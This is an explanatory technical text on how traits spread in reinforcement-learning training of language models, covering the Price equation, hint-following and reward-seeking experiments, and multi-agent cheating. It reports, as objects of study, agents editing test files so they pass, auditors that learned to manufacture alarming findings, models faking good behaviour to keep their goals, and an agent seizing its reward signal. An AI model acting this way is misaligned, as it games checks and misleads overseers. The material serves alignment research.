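A more general result describes how any measurable trait of a model's trajectories changes during training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it as follows. Let s(τ) be the amount of the trait in trajectory τ, for example 1 if the model agrees with a user's suggestion and 0 if it does not. The trait level T is the average of s over the policy's trajectories. An update changes the probability of each trajectory by a factor

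w(τ) = P_new(τ) / P_old(τ).

1. The new trait level is T_new = Σ_τ P_new(τ) · s(τ). Writing P_new as w · P_old turns this into E[w · s], an average over trajectories from the old policy.
2. The new probabilities sum to 1, so E[w] = 1.
3. The change is therefore ΔT = E[w · s] − E[s] = E[w · s] − E[w] · E[s].

The last expression is a covariance, which gives

ΔT = Cov(w, s).

This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency under natural selection. The derivation assumes only that the old policy could produce every trajectory that the new one can. For an agent with tools, the probabilities of the tool replies cancel in w, so the equation also holds when the replies are random.

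Suppose 40% of a coding agent's trajectories contain long comments. The tests pass in 70% of these trajectories and in 20% of the others, so the overall pass rate is 0.4. Suppose also that an update multiplies each trajectory's probability by 1 + 0.1 × (score − 0.4), which is 1.06 for a pass and 0.96 for a failure.

| Trajectory | Probability before | Factor w | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
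| Long comments, pass | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.2968 |
| Long comments, fail | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.1152 |
| No long comments, pass | 0.12 | 1.06 | 0.1272 |
| No long comments, fail | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.4608 |

The share of trajectories with long comments rises from 40% to 41.2%, although the grader only runs the tests. This increase of 0.012 is the covariance between w and the presence of long comments. The increase would be the same whether the comments helped the agent or merely tended to accompany careful work.

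Soubki and colleagues call an increase or decrease in a trait that the reward does not explicitly target "trait hitchhiking". They first simulated it with 512 prompts, each with 16 possible actions. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, and the researchers varied the trait's correlation with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, even though the reward function stayed the same.

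The table treats each trajectory separately, but a neural network cannot adjust one trajectory without affecting others. Huang and colleagues approximate this effect with gradients. If Uᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of trajectory i, then an update on trajectory j with advantage Aⱼ and learning rate η changes the log-probability of i by about

η · Aⱼ · (Uᵢ · Uⱼ).

A trait can therefore become more common on prompts where it is unrelated to the score, because the trajectories that show it there have gradients similar to those of rewarded trajectories on other prompts. The Price equation still holds, since w includes these effects, but the rewards on those prompts do not explain the change.

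### An experiment with hints

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions. In all but one set of runs, each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the options, and this suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The model earned a reward only for a correct answer, whether or not it agreed with the suggestion. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question, and the researchers ran every condition with three random seeds.

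They then measured how much wrong hints influenced the trained models. For each of 512 test questions, they chose two wrong options and measured how much more often the model picked the first when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the second. A model that ignores hints scores zero.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. The effect was close to zero at the end of training when the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints.

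In the 50% condition, the learned policy is far from optimal. A model that follows every hint answers half of the training questions correctly, while one that does the arithmetic can answer all of them. Following hints scores better than guessing among four options, and it was presumably easier for this small model to learn than arithmetic.

Unlike the trait in the simulation, hint-following causes higher training scores when the hints are good enough. This makes it a shortcut, even though the reward function has no term for it.

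The sum of the Price estimates over all updates predicted the final change in hint-following to within 0.033 in every condition. The Price equation is an identity that holds for any update, including supervised fine-tuning, so this agreement mainly tests the estimates, which come from a limited number of sampled responses.

In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base while it learned to solve school mathematics problems. A feature's value for the same text can change when the weights change, which adds a second term, E[w · Δs], to the equation. They removed this term by training only the layers after the one where they measured the features. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates.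 The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened, not to forecast a run. A forecast would also need a rule for how the covariance changes as the policy changes. In the table, for example, the second update depends on whether long comments still accompany passes after the first update.

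### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* proposes such a rule for reward-seeking. It divides the rollouts in an environment, here meaning one type of training task, into those with reward-seeking reasoning and those without. If p is the probability of reward-seeking, S the expected reward with it and L the expected reward without it, then

J = p · S + (1 − p) · L.

L is the "local skill", which consists of habits that work in one environment and may not transfer to others. The difference S − L is the skill gap. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and the model adjusts them through their log-odds. Gradient ascent on J then gives these rates of change:

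- p(1 − p)(S − L) for the log-odds of p;
- p · S(1 − S) for the log-odds of S;
- (1 − p) · L(1 − L) for the log-odds of L.

The post multiplies the rates for S and L by a learnability factor, which describes how quickly each skill improves with practice. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. The post also lets progress in one environment transfer to others.

Suppose p starts at 0.01, S at 0.5 and L at 0.3, and both learnabilities equal 1. The table compares a single environment with 1,000 identical ones in which reward-seeking and its skill transfer fully but local skills do not transfer.

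| Initial rate of change in log-odds | 1 environment | 1,000 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reward-seeking, p | 0.002 | 2.0 |
| Reward-seeking skill, S | 0.0025 | 2.5 |
| Local skill, L | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In the single environment, the local skill catches up after about 3.6 units of time. At that point reward-seeking still occurs in only about 1% of rollouts, and it is a disadvantage from then on. With 1,000 environments, reward-seeking occurs in more than half of the rollouts within about half a unit, while the local skill is still below 0.33.

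When p is small, the number of environments N affects the outcome only through the product N · p. In this example, if the starting probability is ten times lower, reward-seeking needs ten times as many environments to win. This boundary is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and the simulations in *Physics of RL* also produce roughly straight lines. The lines stay roughly straight when environments differ, as long as reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills.

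The post's main hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. It describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic: that each rollout either is or is not reward-seeking, that a single number can describe this tendency, that transfers simply add up, and that getting better at a task by direct means does not help a reward-seeker. The post also assumes training on all environments at once. It proposes testing the model by building small language models with known skill gaps and measuring how the skills transfer. It calls analysing existing large training runs hopeless because no one could isolate the individual assumptions.

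Replies to the post raised further doubts.

- The model has no cost for learning a skill. One reader argued that a network might favour reward-seeking from any starting point if one general skill replaced thousands of local ones. If reward-seeking depended on having the local skill anyway, it would only be an extra expense.
- Transfer is not unique to reward-seeking. Arithmetic is also useful in many environments, so diverse training may favour ordinary general skills.
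- Drives that are specific to a context could make the best strategies there easier to find, which would give them a higher learnability.
- The post calls reward-seeking a necessary condition for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while it has other goals. A reader objected that a model with a mistaken goal might deceive people because that served the goal, without reasoning about reward at all.

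Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that do equally well in training, and that training is far from certain to produce any of them. Inoculation prompting, in which training prompts explicitly permit an unwanted behaviour, may help aligned motives score nearly as well as these.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD). It expresses the training pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities. They intend these measurements as a shared basis for testing qualitative arguments about which traits will spread, and they want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that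 developers can act on the cause.

Van der Weij and colleagues verified TSD empirically across different training pipelines and models, which supports it as a description of how traits change. Whether a particular model becomes a reward-seeker still depends on how common the trait is at the start, how much it helps, and how it transfers, which must all be measured for that model.

### Measuring reward-seeking

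If the grader rewards the intended behaviour, training scores cannot show whether a model is trying to satisfy the grader or to achieve the intended goal. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what a model believes about its grader and observe whether its behaviour changes.

Changing one belief would not be enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives the example of a model that learns that its grader prefers list comprehensions to for-loops, two ways of writing the same operation in Python. If the model starts to write list comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users prefer them as well. The method has to put the two in conflict:

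1. Write synthetic documents that describe the grader as preferring one behaviour and users or developers as preferring another.
2. Fine-tune the model on these documents so that it absorbs the beliefs, which then do not have to appear in the prompt.
3. Give the model ordinary tasks and measure how often it adopts each party's preferred behaviour.

Because the conflict is absent from the prompt, the test is less likely to alert the model that it is being tested.

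Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. A look-up table would not respond to new beliefs about the grader, so this result is evidence that the run strengthened a tendency to act on such beliefs. The result comes from a single training run and does not show that the model reasons about reward in every task.

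*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a replication on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The training did not increase reward-seeking. This does not contradict the o3 result, because the two models differ in many ways, including their starting points and training tasks. Neither study varied diversity, so the results can't show whether greater diversity caused the effect in o3. Together they suggest that this kind of training can produce reward-seeking but does not always do so.

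### When the agent can influence its reward

The history MDP assumes a fixed reward rule that belongs to the environment, but the agent may still be able to influence its score by illegitimate means. Suppose the agent in the bug example can also edit the test file so that the final test always passes. The file is then part of the hidden state, and the MDP remains exact. Editing the file has a return of 1, while the honest policy of searching and patching has a return of 0.9. The optimal policy therefore tampers with the test, and nothing in the MDP marks this as a mistake. MONA, which stops credit from passing between steps, would not prevent the tampering, because a single edit is enough.

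A grader can be vulnerable even if the agent cannot access its code. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own, one for how concerning the findings were and one for whether the auditor found a planted behaviour. With these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

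They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and included some targets with nothing to find. The comparisons were harder to exploit, and the harmless targets kept false alarms rare. The best version scored 72.7 for audit quality, and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0.

Comparisons can also weaken the assumption of a fixed reward. If both investigations come from the model in training, an investigation that wins against an early version may lose against a later one. The expected reward for the same history and action then changes during training. Comparing against a fixed set of reference investigations would avoid this.

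The MDP also does not specify how the agent conceives of the reward. A reader of *Physics of RL* distinguished whether a model plans ahead from whether it treats the grading process as something it can change, two questions that the contrast between look-up tables and reward-seekers can blur. The reader's example was a health agent rewarded according to a user's heart rate, sleep and steps.

| | Treats grading as part of the world | Treats grading as fixed |
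|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Makes a plan to seize control of its own reward signal | Makes a plan to force the user to exercise |
| Does not plan ahead | Learns by trial and error to alter the signal | Learns by trial and error to put pressure on the user |

The post's author replied that the toy model only distinguishes models that think about the grading process from those that do not. A reward-seeker could still behave as intended, for instance by reasoning about what a good grader would reward.

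### When episodes and agents are not separate

The return in the history MDP ends with the episode, but the trainer then uses the episode to update the weights. A model that behaves well in training so that updates leave its goals unchanged is acting on an effect that its return does not include. Training does not optimise for this effect, but it can still make the trait more common. By the Price equation, this happens if trajectories with the trait gain probability on average, for instance because the model tries harder to score well.

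Episodes can also affect one another through stored text. If agents write notes that later agents read, the environment changes during training as the policy adds more notes.

Other agents can also make the environment change during training. A teammate's messages are part of the history, just like tool replies, and a teammate with a fixed policy is part of the environment. If the teammate is another copy of the model in training, its behaviour changes with every update, so the probability of a given reply to the same history changes too. Treating all the copies as one agent with a shared score restores a fixed decision process, but all the copies' actions then share the credit for one result.

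Even when policies are fixed, testing each agent alone may miss histories after which it is likely to cheat. A policy can have a low probability of cheating after one history and a high probability after another in which a teammate's cheat was accepted. If training and testing include only the first history, they give no information about how the policy behaves after the second.

Suppose each agent in a long chain sees only the previous agent's work, and all cheats are accepted. An agent cheats 5% of the time when it works alone or follows honest work, and 85% of the time after a cheat. The long-run share x of agents that cheat satisfies

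x = 0.85x + 0.05(1 − x),

so x is 0.25. A test of single agents would find a cheating rate of 5%, while a quarter of the agents in the chain would cheat with the same weights.
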